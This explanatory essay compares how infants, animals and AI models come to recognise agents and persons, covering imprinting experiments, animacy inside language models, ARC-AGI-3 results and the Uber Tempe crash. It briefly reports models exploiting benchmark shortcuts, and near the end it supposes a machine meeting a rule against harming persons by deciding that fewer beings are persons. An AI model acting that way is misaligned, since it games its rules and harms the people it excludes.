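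Wrong labels would be common outside the experiment. If the network classified things as animate or inanimate by whether they moved by themselves, it would mislabel both the leaves in the windy yard and a sleeping dog. The mover cue was wrong about a third of the time and still worked, but the program used it only to collect examples, and later recognised hands by their appearance and their connection to the rest of the body. An unreliable cue is less risky when it guides learning than when it determines what the machine will predict.

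Animals may deal with unreliable cues by combining several of them. Queen Mary University of London describes a model by Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort (2026) in which newborn animals reduce false alarms by combining several weak, unlearned biases. A useful experiment would give Treger and Ullman's network several unreliable cues of this kind instead of one perfect label. According to the university's report, testing the model on artificial systems would be interesting.

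Treger and Ullman also did little to tune their networks' settings, so the unlabelled network might have done better with different ones. Their results are good evidence that a relevant category can save a learner a lot of data, but much weaker evidence that the category has to be innate, because the researchers either supplied it or taught it. Treger and Ullman call it an open question whether the benefit extends to large models and realistic tasks, and their own test of large models uses similarly simple scenes.

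### Chicks and artificial agents in the same chamber

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University studies how far general learning can go without labels or cues designed for a particular subject matter. The researchers copy the animals' controlled surroundings in a video game engine and train artificial agents there, so that the animals and machines have similar experiences. They then give both the same tests.

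Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, used an earlier experiment in which chicks hatched in the dark and then lived alone for a week with one virtual object. It rocked back and forth on a screen, so the chicks saw it from only a limited range of angles. In the second week, the researchers tested whether the chicks stayed near the object and whether they could recognise it from other angles when an unfamiliar object appeared on the opposite screen.

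The 312 artificial agents saw the copied chamber through a simulated camera and could move around it. The researchers trained them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent comes to repeat actions that bring rewards. The only reward was for curiosity, and it was larger when the agents saw something new or hard to predict. The researchers stopped the agents' learning before the test to imitate the end of the period in which chicks imprint.

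All the chicks imprinted on their object, but only 37 per cent of the agents did. When the object appeared from new angles, 87 per cent of the chicks recognised it, compared with 5 per cent of the agents. Another 21 per cent of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which often looked more like the picture they had seen in training.

Chicks might have done better because they have inborn preferences that the agents lacked. But the experiment can't show this, because the agents also had very simple visual systems, with only two layers for processing images. Their reward for novelty may also have been unsuitable, since imprinting means staying with something familiar.

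A later study suggests that the chamber contained the necessary information. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) recorded 10,000 pictures from each of four copied chambers and trained larger networks on them without labels. They then added a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart using the networks' internal activity. The classifier was right 68.5 to 82.6 per cent of the time on viewing angles it had not trained on, depending on how the network had learned.

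This task was easier than the chicks' in that the classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, whereas nobody told the chicks which object was which. The classifier still did better than chance when it learned from only one range. The networks also did not have to decide where to go, so the study shows what a network can learn to recognize in the chamber but not whether it would behave like a chick.

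Even these networks had some built-in structure, because they used convolution. Before any training in the chamber, the classifier scored 60.1 per cent using information from a 10-layer network and 76.1 per cent using information from a 34-layer one. Training improved the smaller network much more, and its best version reached 88.9 per cent. So built-in structure and learning could partly replace each other, but this structure concerned pictures in general, not agents.

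### Artificial fish that learn to form groups

Of the laboratory's experiments, one on social behaviour comes closest to addressing a category of agents. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) raised artificial fish together in a virtual tank. Like the artificial chicks, the fish saw through a simulated camera and learned by reinforcement learning with a reward for curiosity. They had no rule for approaching other fish.

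At first they moved at random, but during training they came closer together and turned towards each other more often, much as young zebrafish do. In another experiment, the researchers raised blue and orange fish in separate groups. Most of the fish later preferred companions of the colour they had grown up with. This preference was stronger than in real zebrafish, which spent about 62 per cent of their time with the familiar kind. The preference weakened when the researchers nearly removed the reward for curiosity.

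McGraw and colleagues argue that other fish are the least predictable things in a young fish's surroundings, so a curious learner will tend to follow them. An interest in agents could plausibly develop this way without an inborn preference for them. But the tank contained no moving, inanimate thing for the fish to follow instead. If a curious fish would follow a piece of weed in a turbulent current just as readily, it has learned to follow whatever is hard to predict and has no category of animate things.

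Fish that grew up alone showed little or no preference for either colour, so the preference required experience of other fish. Learning of this kind can't explain the preferences that chicks show before they have seen any other animal.

### Whether the comparisons tested animacy

None of these comparisons tested whether the artificial learners could tell animate things from inanimate ones. The artificial chicks learned about objects. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, from the same laboratory, extended the method to separating objects from their backgrounds. The artificial fish learned to prefer one group of fish to another. These results show that some abilities can develop without priors about a particular subject, but they don't show whether a category of animate beings can develop that way too.

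Not all of the laboratory's findings favour learning, even for objects. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes experiments with 16 chicks that hatched in the dark and lived with only virtual objects. It concludes that the chicks still expected objects to continue to exist out of sight despite evidence against this. An expectation that experience does not easily change is closer to a hard prior than to something a general learner picks up from what it sees.

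More recently, the laboratory has emphasized the body as a source of built-in structure. In a conference talk, *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, Samantha Wood (2026) argues that perception and thought can develop from general-purpose networks in bodies suited to particular tasks. In one small example, the artificial fish tended to swim one behind another, while real fish also swam side by side, probably because the artificial fish had one eye at the front and real fish have an eye on each side.

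The laboratory could test animacy directly by showing its artificial chicks two discs, one that changes speed and one that does not. Before training, the connections in the chicks' networks are random, so the chicks should have no consistent preference unless their bodies or network architecture create one. If they preferred the speed-changing disc after growing up with a moving companion, learning could explain a similar preference in an experienced animal, but not in a newly hatched chick.

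## What large models learn without built-in categories

Large language models begin without a category of agents, as the artificial chicks and fish did, but they train on far more data. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and no labels mark which words stand for living things. Researchers can test whether the trained model has learned to distinguish living from nonliving things anyway.

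### People and things in unfinished sentences

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) tested whether four small models had learned which actions only a person can do. It used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which fits a thing such as a flash or an explosion. Only the verb differs, so a model that treats the two sentences differently must be using what it has learned about the verb.

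A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, which is higher if the word is more likely to come next. For each sentence, Punzo and colleagues averaged the scores of 400 to 450 words for people, such as "officer" and "farmer", and of a similar number of words for inanimate things:

preference for people = average score of person words − average score of thing words

A model passed a pair if this preference was above zero after "examined" and below zero after "blinded". A model that guessed separately on each sentence would pass 25 per cent of the time. The four models passed between 45 and 50 per cent of 9,532 pairs. GPT-2, from 2019, did as well as much larger models from 2024 and 2025.

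The pass rate probably understates what the models learned. If a model's preference for people is 3 after "examined" and 1 after "blinded", the verb has shifted the preference in the right direction, but the model still fails because it favours people both times. However, all the animate words referred to people, so the test can't show whether the models group a dog with people or with inanimate things.

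Language models probably learn more than a fixed list of animate nouns. Punzo and colleagues cite earlier work by Michael Hanna and others in which models also adjusted to contexts that treated a normally inanimate thing as animate.

### Tracing the distinction inside a model

Punzo and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that produce the preference. They used only pairs that the model had passed, and worked like this:

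1. Run the model on the "examined" sentence and record the activity on its internal connections.
2. Run it on the "blinded" sentence, but replace the activity on some connections with the activity recorded in the first run.
3. Measure how far the swap moves the model's preference towards the one it had for "examined".

share recovered = (preference after the swap − preference for "blinded") ÷ (preference for "examined" − preference for "blinded")

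Suppose the preference is 2 for "examined" and −1 for "blinded", and a swap raises the −1 to 1.55. The swap has then recovered 2.55 of the 3 points, or 85 per cent. The researchers looked for a small set of connections that recovered at least this share on average. Testing each connection separately would have taken too long, so they first ranked the connections with a quicker estimate of their influence.

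In Qwen 3, fewer than 2 per cent of the connections were enough, while the other three models needed between 7 and 13 per cent. Random sets of the same size recovered almost nothing, so the highly ranked connections did matter. The most important components ran from the first layer to the later ones, and the sufficient sets were larger and more spread out than those other researchers had found for tasks such as naming a country's capital.

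Even so, removing just the 20 highest-ranked connections nearly abolished the preference in all four models. Some of the most important connections feed the first layer, where information about the verb is already available, and later layers turn this information into a preference for people or things. Cutting the early connections may therefore abolish the preference by keeping information about the verb from reaching the rest of the model. That would disrupt many other tasks too, so the result doesn't show that these connections deal only with animacy.

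Punzo and colleagues tested whether the same connections support other judgements about animacy by using sentences from a collection of grammar tests, such as "Amanda was respected by some", and by using names instead of ordinary nouns as endings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the selected connections, with the whole model's result in brackets.

| Model | New sentences | Names as endings | Both changes |
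|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95 (85) | 69 (100) | 5 (86) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 (92) | 83 (100) | 47 (84) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91 (89) | 89 (100) | 17 (94) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33 (84) | 79 (100) | 52 (94) |

The connections mostly still worked with one change but not with both, although the whole models did well. So each model must use other connections for some judgements about animacy. Punzo and colleagues suggest that animacy depends on too many things for one mechanism to cover it. It is also possible that their method finds only the connections needed for a particular set of sentences. The tests on newly hatched chicks similarly left it unclear whether the chicks have one category or several unconnected detectors.

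### Woodward's task for vision-language models

A model that knows which nouns go with "examined" may still be unable to predict what an agent will do. Treger and Ullman tested this kind of prediction by turning Woodward's reaching task into short cartoon videos, which they showed to 200 adults and eight vision-language models (models that take in pictures as well as text).

In half of the videos, an animate actor such as a girl or a dog moves to one of two objects. The screen goes grey, and the objects reappear with their positions swapped. The viewer then chooses between two pictures of what happens next, which show the actor at either the same object or the same place. In the other videos, a swinging pendulum pushes an inanimate thing, such as a ball, towards one of the objects. As in the training experiments, the correct answer was "same object" for animate actors and "same place" for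 inanimate ones. Each adult watched one video. The models received all 200, each as a series of at most ten still frames.

The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the difference in percentage points between how often a viewer chose "same object" for animate actors and for inanimate ones.

| Viewer | Correct, animate (%) | Correct, inanimate (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
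| Adults | 75 | 81 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 | −12 |

A viewer who always chose "same place" would score 0 on the animate videos and 100 on the inanimate ones. Claude Opus 4.6 leans towards "same place" and GPT-5.2 towards "same object", which is why their scores are so uneven. But both models' answers also depended a good deal on whether the actor was animate. Opus 4.6, for example, chose "same object" for 37 per cent of the animate actors and 6 per cent of the inanimate ones.

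With 100 videos of each kind, a difference of up to about 14 points could easily be due to chance. By this measure, four of the eight models clearly responded differently to the two kinds of video, and the other four showed no sign of it.

Treger and Ullman reach the harsher conclusion that five of the eight models recognise animate things but, unlike infants, don't use this to predict what those things will do. When asked whether each actor was animate, the models were right 98 per cent of the time on average, yet these five scored between 35 and 53 per cent on the animate videos. The conclusion seems right for four of them, which had the category without the expectations that normally go with it. It is too strong for Opus 4.6, which made different predictions for the two kinds of actor but was biased towards the old place.

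Even the four more successful models may not have been responding to animacy. Only the inanimate videos contained a pendulum, so a model could have ignored what the actor was and learned that things hit by a pendulum repeat their movements. Videos of a girl being pushed and a ball moving by itself would help distinguish between these explanations. The "correct" answers are also partly a matter of opinion. A girl who has just been to the cake might well want the bag next, and a quarter of the adults chose the answer that counted as wrong. Qwen 3.5 Plus gave the expected answer more consistently than people did, but that doesn't show that it understands girls better.

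Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon are both newer than any model in the table. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon on a general index of model ability. The gap between the stronger and weaker models in the table suggests that newer ones would do at least as well. But a model can improve a great deal and still lean strongly towards one answer, as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did.

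### Core knowledge in multimodal models

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested a wider range of abilities. Their benchmark has 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, covering twelve abilities that children develop at different ages, and they gave it to 230 models. Three of the abilities are especially relevant to objects and agents: knowing that hidden things still exist, working out what someone else can see, and working out what someone else wants. These are the scores of people and three of the models, in per cent:

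| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 | QVQ-72B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | 88 | 53 | 57 | 53 |
| What others see | 92 | 43 | 55 | 83 |
| What others want | 82 | 85 | 88 | 31 |

Li, Gao and colleagues conclude that models lack core knowledge, because they do worst on the abilities that children develop first. For agents, this conclusion depends on how we classify the ability to work out what others want. The researchers follow Jean Piaget's stages of development and put it in the last stage, with abstract reasoning, but infants in Woodward's task attribute goals in their first year. If we class it with the early abilities, GPT-4o and o1 do as well as people on the part of core knowledge that concerns goals, and their main weaknesses are in other areas. The benchmark's questions may well be harder than the infant tests, which would make the models' success more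 impressive.

Models also differ in which of these tasks they do well. QVQ-72B-Preview did nearly as well as people at judging what others see but very badly at judging what others want, while GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern. Whatever these models learned about other minds, they did not learn it in a fixed order from simple to complex.

Larger models did better on most of the later abilities, but improved much less on most of the early ones and got slightly worse at working out what others see. Describing the concept behind each question raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent, while most other changes to the instructions didn't help. So a model may have knowledge that it doesn't apply until someone points out that it is relevant. This could explain why a model can correctly call a cartoon girl animate and then predict her movements as if she were a ball.

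To check whether correct answers reflected understanding, the researchers altered 45 of the questions so that the wording stayed the same but the right answer was the opposite. One original question shows a bridge that only looks narrower in the distance. A model that has learned to answer "it's just perspective" whenever it sees such a picture will get the original right and the altered version wrong. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions. This is a reason to distrust high scores in general, but because the 45 questions are spread over many abilities, it is little evidence about agents.

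The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, so the percentages apply to an earlier generation. Shortcuts are likely to remain a problem in newer models, because a more capable model can also find more effective shortcuts.

### Games that assume only core knowledge

In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet published ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles based on core knowledge and now known as ARC-AGI-1. He wanted to compare how efficiently people and machines learn something new, so he tried to exclude anything that depends on schooling, language or culture. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) lists the prior knowledge he allowed: that there are distinct objects, that agents act towards goals, and the basics of number and geometry.

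The puzzles don't require these assumptions to be innate. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes them as knowledge that children typically acquire before the age of four. A fair comparison depends on every person taking the test already having them.

The third version, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, receives no instructions, and has to discover the rules and the aim by acting. The designers allowed an assumption called "agentness", which means recognising that some objects have intentions and pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers and pictures of familiar things such as keys. A model therefore can't recognise an agent in these games by its name or its human shape.

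The score for each level depends on how many actions the machine needs compared with a good human player:

level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

If the human took 10 actions, a machine that took 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that took 100 scores 1 per cent. The formula caps the credit for using fewer actions than the human and gives later levels more weight.

When the games came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it keep notes. With different software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent in December with the second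 kind of software.

The software makes a large difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the second kind even with its reasoning set to "none". OpenAI had already reported a similar effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where an earlier model did much better once it could keep its reasoning between turns and condense its history. Some of the failures in the spring may therefore have been failures of memory. A model that loses what it worked out about a moving shape will play badly even if it had correctly identified that the shape was chasing something.

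This rise makes it hard to argue that a machine needs a hand-built category of agents to do well on such games. It is weaker evidence about whether the models recognise agents. Each game combines several mechanics and gets a single score, so a high total doesn't show how well a model handles objects with goals, or how many of the games depend on them.

High scores may also come from practice on similar material. In a test on the earlier puzzles, Gemini 3 used ARC's code for matching numbers to colours, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The foundation takes this as a sign that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training. For the third version, it keeps the scored games private and deliberately makes them unlike the public ones. This reduces the problem, but developers could still have models practise on games they invent themselves.

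### Categories that models inherit from people

The main difficulty in comparing these models with infants is that people produced the models' training data. English speakers write "the woman who" but "the stone that", and "someone" for a person but "something" for a rock. Punzo and colleagues note that animacy affects grammar and word order in many languages. A model has to follow these patterns to predict text well, so it can recover the distinction writers already make between people and things without ever seeing anything move.

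Luo and colleagues point out that core knowledge appears in children too early to come from language, and that children probably use it to learn language. A language model starts with language instead. The researchers don't take this as proof that such models can't acquire core knowledge, and they expect pictures and video to help.

But pictures reflect human categories too. Treger and Ullman mention a collection of 5.86 billion images with accompanying text, which often names the people and animals in them. Removing the text wouldn't remove all human influence. Even the unlabelled photographs used to train one of the networks compared with babies' brains were taken by people, who tend to put a dog in the middle of the picture and a fence at the edge.

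A model's training data may also include descriptions of the test. Accounts of Woodward's experiment, including what the babies expected, have been in print since 1998. A model that recognises the set-up in a cartoon could give the right answer by recalling the published result.

It may not matter to a designer where a model got the distinction, as long as it works. If human text and pictures are plentiful, these results are a good reason not to build the category in by hand. But a category learned from such data is likely to be least reliable for things people have written little about, such as a new kind of robot or an unfamiliar sea creature. An infant who relies on cues like self-started movement can apply them to anything that moves, even if it has no name.

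Researchers could test this with an unnamed shape in place of the girl and the ball. They could show a large model videos of a plain box like Luo and Baillargeon's, which started moving by itself in some cases and moved only after something hit it in others. If the model predicted that only the self-starting box would follow its object, its category would extend beyond the things people have described to it.

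That still wouldn't show that the model had discovered the category from experience. As with the networks compared with babies' brains, showing that would take a network trained only on something close to what a baby sees, such as silent video from a camera on an infant's head. Parents also choose what to put in front of a baby, but such a network couldn't learn the category from captions, grammar or descriptions of Woodward's results.

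## How a machine should come to recognise persons

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019) as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which left enough time to stop, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

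### What the car's categories did

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the software and found that it put each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". To predict where an object would go, the software combined the usual goal of that class with the object's earlier positions. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and assumed they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and in effect treated it as a new object.

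Herzberg was crossing from the car's left. The software recorded the following:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
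| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

A few of Herzberg's earlier positions would have shown that she was walking towards the car's lane, but the software dropped them each time it reclassified her. When a class lasted long enough for new positions to build up, the software assumed she had the goal of that class and predicted that she would travel up the left lane like a car or a cyclist. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards, and by 1.2 seconds it was too late to steer round her.

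Uber's software treated one woman as a series of new objects because it kept changing how it classified her. The ten-month-olds in Xu and Carey's study made the opposite mistake when they did not count a duck and a ball as two objects.

The software also did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier document from the investigation, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report notes, however, that the software could have predicted such a crossing from Herzberg's speed and direction if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a road, so the company had reason to expect such crossings.

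The built-in categories therefore contributed in two ways. Because of them, the software assigned Herzberg the wrong goals, and its memory of her depended on how it categorised her. The wrong labels are a separate problem, because a system that had learned its own categories could also mistake a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. A tracker with no categories would probably have done better, since it would have predicted that she would keep walking. But it would do worse with a child standing still at the kerb, who might step out at any moment.

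Other failures had nothing to do with categories. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. It was also not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to prevent interference between the radars, and cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

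Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and can predict that a pedestrian will cross anywhere. The company ran a new version on the sensor data from the crash and reported that the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. The new version differed in other ways too, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from these two changes.

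### Agents and beings whose interests count

To avoid Herzberg, the car only needed to predict her path. It did not need to represent that hitting her would be worse than hitting an empty bicycle. But a machine that has to choose between two harms, or decide whose wishes to respect, has to recognise what philosophers call moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. An octopus might be a moral patient without being a person in the ethical sense, if its suffering matters but matters less than ours.

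The cues that mark agents are poor evidence of who is a moral patient. An unconscious person lying face down in the road does not start to move, pursue a goal or show a face, while a robot vacuum cleaner does the first two. Spelke's separate system for social beings comes closer to what a machine would need, but even that may classify an animated ball with a cartoon face as a social being.

Four cases are useful for testing any proposal. An infant clearly matters, though it does little that looks like pursuing a goal. An octopus does much that does, but it looks nothing like us. A chatbot talks as we do, but nobody knows how to establish whether it feels anything. A cartoon character has a face and is shown making plans and losing its temper, but it certainly feels nothing.

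### A crude detector that trains a learned concept

Most people recognise other people and care about at least some of them, so a designer might try to copy how the brain does this. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the brain must do it indirectly. Turner imagines a designer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows where in the network that concept will be or what form it will take, so nobody can write a rule then that connects it to the AI's motives.

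Turner infers that genes likewise cannot specify a circuit that fires when you think about your family, because where and how that thought will form in the brain is unpredictable. Genes can connect a circuit to the eye, since the eye's wiring is predictable, and Turner has no objection to an inborn detector for cute faces.

Turner considers whether genes could point to the concept of a person because it might form in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently, so a circuit aimed at the usual place would miss their concept of a person, yet they still care about others. People born blind do develop face areas in the usual places, which weakens this reply, although a face area is a long way from a concept of a person. Turner's estimate of the probability that evolution had found some way round the problem started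 below 4 per cent, rose to about 8 after a conversation with another researcher, Richard Ngo, and then fell to 3.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a guide to AI safety, starts from the same problem and proposes a solution. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) divides the brain into a part that learns almost everything from scratch, including the cortex, and a part that genes specify, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The two parts work together like this:

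1. Inborn detectors respond to rough signs of another human being, such as a face, a way of walking or a voice.
2. Any of these detectors can switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag.
3. A reflex turns the eyes and the attention towards whatever set off the detector.
4. The learning part of the brain finds out which thoughts go with the flag and begins to predict it.
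5. Eventually the prediction can switch on the flag by itself. The thought of an absent friend then has some of the effect of seeing her.

The reflex keeps the brain from learning the wrong association. In Byrnes's example, a spider runs past someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift. If attention stayed on the daydream, the brain would learn to connect fear with the singer.

Ullman and colleagues' program for finding hands worked on the same principle, and imprinting may too. Byrnes suggests, in an earlier article on symbol grounding (his name for the problem of connecting learned concepts to inborn reactions), that a gosling has a detector for mother-like things that is crude enough to accept a boot or a box. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, this detector trains a circuit to recognise one particular object. After that the circuit stops learning. A commenter on Turner's article proposes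 much the same thing under the name "proxy matching", in which the inborn circuit only has to pick out the right concept from the alternatives early on, and that concept can then take over.

Turner's argument rules out only a direct connection between genes and a learned concept, so it is compatible with Byrnes's account. It may also apply less to machine designers than to genes, because a designer can look inside a network after training. But the connections that Punzo and colleagues found behind animacy judgements did not carry over reliably to new tests, so if a designer tied a machine's concern for people to similar connections, that concern might fail in unfamiliar situations.

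Recognising people does not by itself mean caring about them. Byrnes thinks that when the flag comes on, attention briefly shifts away from one's own bodily feelings, so any feeling the brain represents at that moment is probably about the other person. If the brain has marked that person as a friend, their apparent pleasure is rewarding. If it has marked them as an enemy, their pleasure is unpleasant and their suffering is rewarding. The same circuit would therefore produce both compassion and spite, and a designer would want to copy only the part that produces compassion. Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the learned predictions but much less so about this part of the account, and he can only guess where in the brain the flag might be. In a 2026 preprint, he still describes the account as a sketch.

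A machine built on this plan should recognise an infant immediately from its face or its cry, without any evidence of goals. It would probably overlook an octopus, which has no human face, walk or voice. A cartoon character with large eyes could easily set off the face detector, just as human faces set off the one in chicks, and a chatbot with a human voice would set off the voice detector. A chatbot that only writes would not trigger any detector directly, but the learned prediction might still switch on the flag, because exchanging messages with it is much like exchanging messages with a friend.

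People make mistakes of both kinds. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) gives two examples of sympathy that goes too far, which are strong concern for teddy bears and the attempt by Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, to help the chatbot LaMDA. He gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example of sympathy that fails. The flag may not come on if we pay attention to someone's deformities instead of their face, or think of them as a kind of automaton.

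Some of these failures are motivated. Seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, and we can end the unpleasantness by helping, but also by looking away or by coming to believe that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't count. A machine that felt something like sympathy would have the same incentive.

### Defining agents by their behaviour

A designer could avoid faces and voices altogether and look only at what a thing does. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGill and Shane Legg compare two ways of explaining behaviour. To explain something as a device, we give a rule that turns its inputs into outputs. To explain it as an agent, we give a goal and assume that it acts so as to achieve it. Bayes's rule then gives the probability that it is an agent:

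P(agent | behaviour) = P(agent) × P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(agent) × P(behaviour | agent) + P(device) × P(behaviour | device)]

P(behaviour | agent) is the probability of the behaviour, averaged over all the goals the thing might have, with more plausible goals given more weight. P(behaviour | device) is averaged in the same way over rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program had no alternative to explaining every movement by a goal, and this comparison supplies one.

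A thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it. That short rule predicts everything it does. We could make the same predictions by assuming that it has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, but only if we add that heating makes rooms warmer. If we give simpler explanations a higher starting probability, the rule is therefore more probable. If it starts out 30 times as probable as the goal, and both fit the behaviour equally well, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 1 in 31, or about 3 per cent. A person who wants the room at 20 degrees might light a fire, shut a window or telephone the landlord. Predicting all this with rules would take a very long list, but the goal can be stated as briefly as before.

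Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents differently in *Discovering Agents* (2022). Roughly, a system is an agent if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions in each situation. In simplified form, the test is whether there are two possible sets of effects, E and E′, for which

policy under E ≠ policy under E′

To apply this to the thermostat, we could swap some wires so that its "on" signal starts a cooler. On a cold day an ordinary thermostat would keep sending the signal, and the room would get colder. Its policy hasn't changed, so it isn't an agent. But an engineer who knew about the cooler would have designed the thermostat to send the signal on hot days. The engineer and the thermostat together do adapt, so whether we find an agent depends on how much we count as part of the system.

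These are reasonable definitions of agency, but they would be a bad way to decide who matters. "Cries when hungry" is a short rule that explains much of what a newborn does, so Orseau and colleagues' comparison might well class a newborn as a device. A newborn might also keep crying for some time after crying had stopped bringing milk, and so do badly on Kenton and colleagues' test. Neither result would make it all right to neglect newborns. By contrast, an octopus that tried another way into a jar when the lid was stuck would do well on both tests.

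A chatbot that can operate a computer would also do well. If it learned that the "save" command now deletes files, it would stop using the command. Taking account of what its actions do is a good reason to supervise it, but very little evidence about whether anything is good or bad for it. Kenton and colleagues developed their definition to help analyse the safety of AI systems, and a system can be dangerous without having any interests.

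The two definitions classify the cartoon character differently. On one, the circle that jumps over barriers in Gergely and colleagues' film is probably an agent, because a goal is the easiest explanation of its movement for an observer who knows only what happens on the screen. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, the circle isn't an agent, though the animator who drew it is, because the film would run the same way even if jumping had some other effect in the circle's world.

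### Learning the boundary from people

The remaining possibility is to train the machine to generalise from human judgements about who or what deserves consideration, either collected by the designer or already absorbed by a language model from text. This gets the easy cases right, since nearly everyone agrees that infants matter, and nobody who is asked directly would say that a cartoon character can be harmed. But the designer does have to ask, because a machine trained on people's reactions in the cinema might learn to give cartoon characters a great deal of consideration.

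The obvious weakness of learning from human judgements is that the machine also learns our prejudices. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested language models for one such prejudice, using a benchmark of 1,003 items about discrimination against animals because of their species. The models reliably recognised speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. When forced to choose between saving one human and saving several animals, they chose the human more often than human participants did.

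The models' answers depended on more than species. When a description gave a human and an animal equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for the human. But when asked to write about harming animals, they often justified harm to farmed animals and refused to justify harm to others. The models seem to have learned which animals people eat. Differences in what the animals can feel or think do not easily explain the pattern, since a pig is much like a dog in both.

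These results cover what models from 2025 or earlier write, which might differ from what they would do if they ran a farm. Developers also train models to give acceptable answers on moral questions, so some of the pattern may come from that training and not from the text the models first learned from.

Human judgements also change. A machine that had learned from the owners of slave ships would not have counted the people in the hold as persons. More recently, the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognised octopuses and other cephalopods as sentient, along with crustaceans such as crabs. A machine trained mostly on older text might treat octopuses as food rather than as sentient animals.

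Chatbots are the hardest case for this method. People disagree about whether chatbots could have interests, and a company that sells one can influence its users' opinions by training it to deny having feelings or to talk about them movingly. If those opinions then become training data for the next model, the company has in effect supplied its own evidence.

### Whether to fix the category at human beings

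A designer might specify by hand that every human being is a person and nothing else is. The main advantage of such a hard prior is that it resists redefinition. A machine instructed not to harm persons can comply by being careful, but it could also comply by deciding that fewer beings are persons, much as people avoid the discomfort of sympathy by deciding that someone doesn't count. If the boundary is open to argument, somebody who wants the machine to hurt people can try to convince it that some of them aren't persons.

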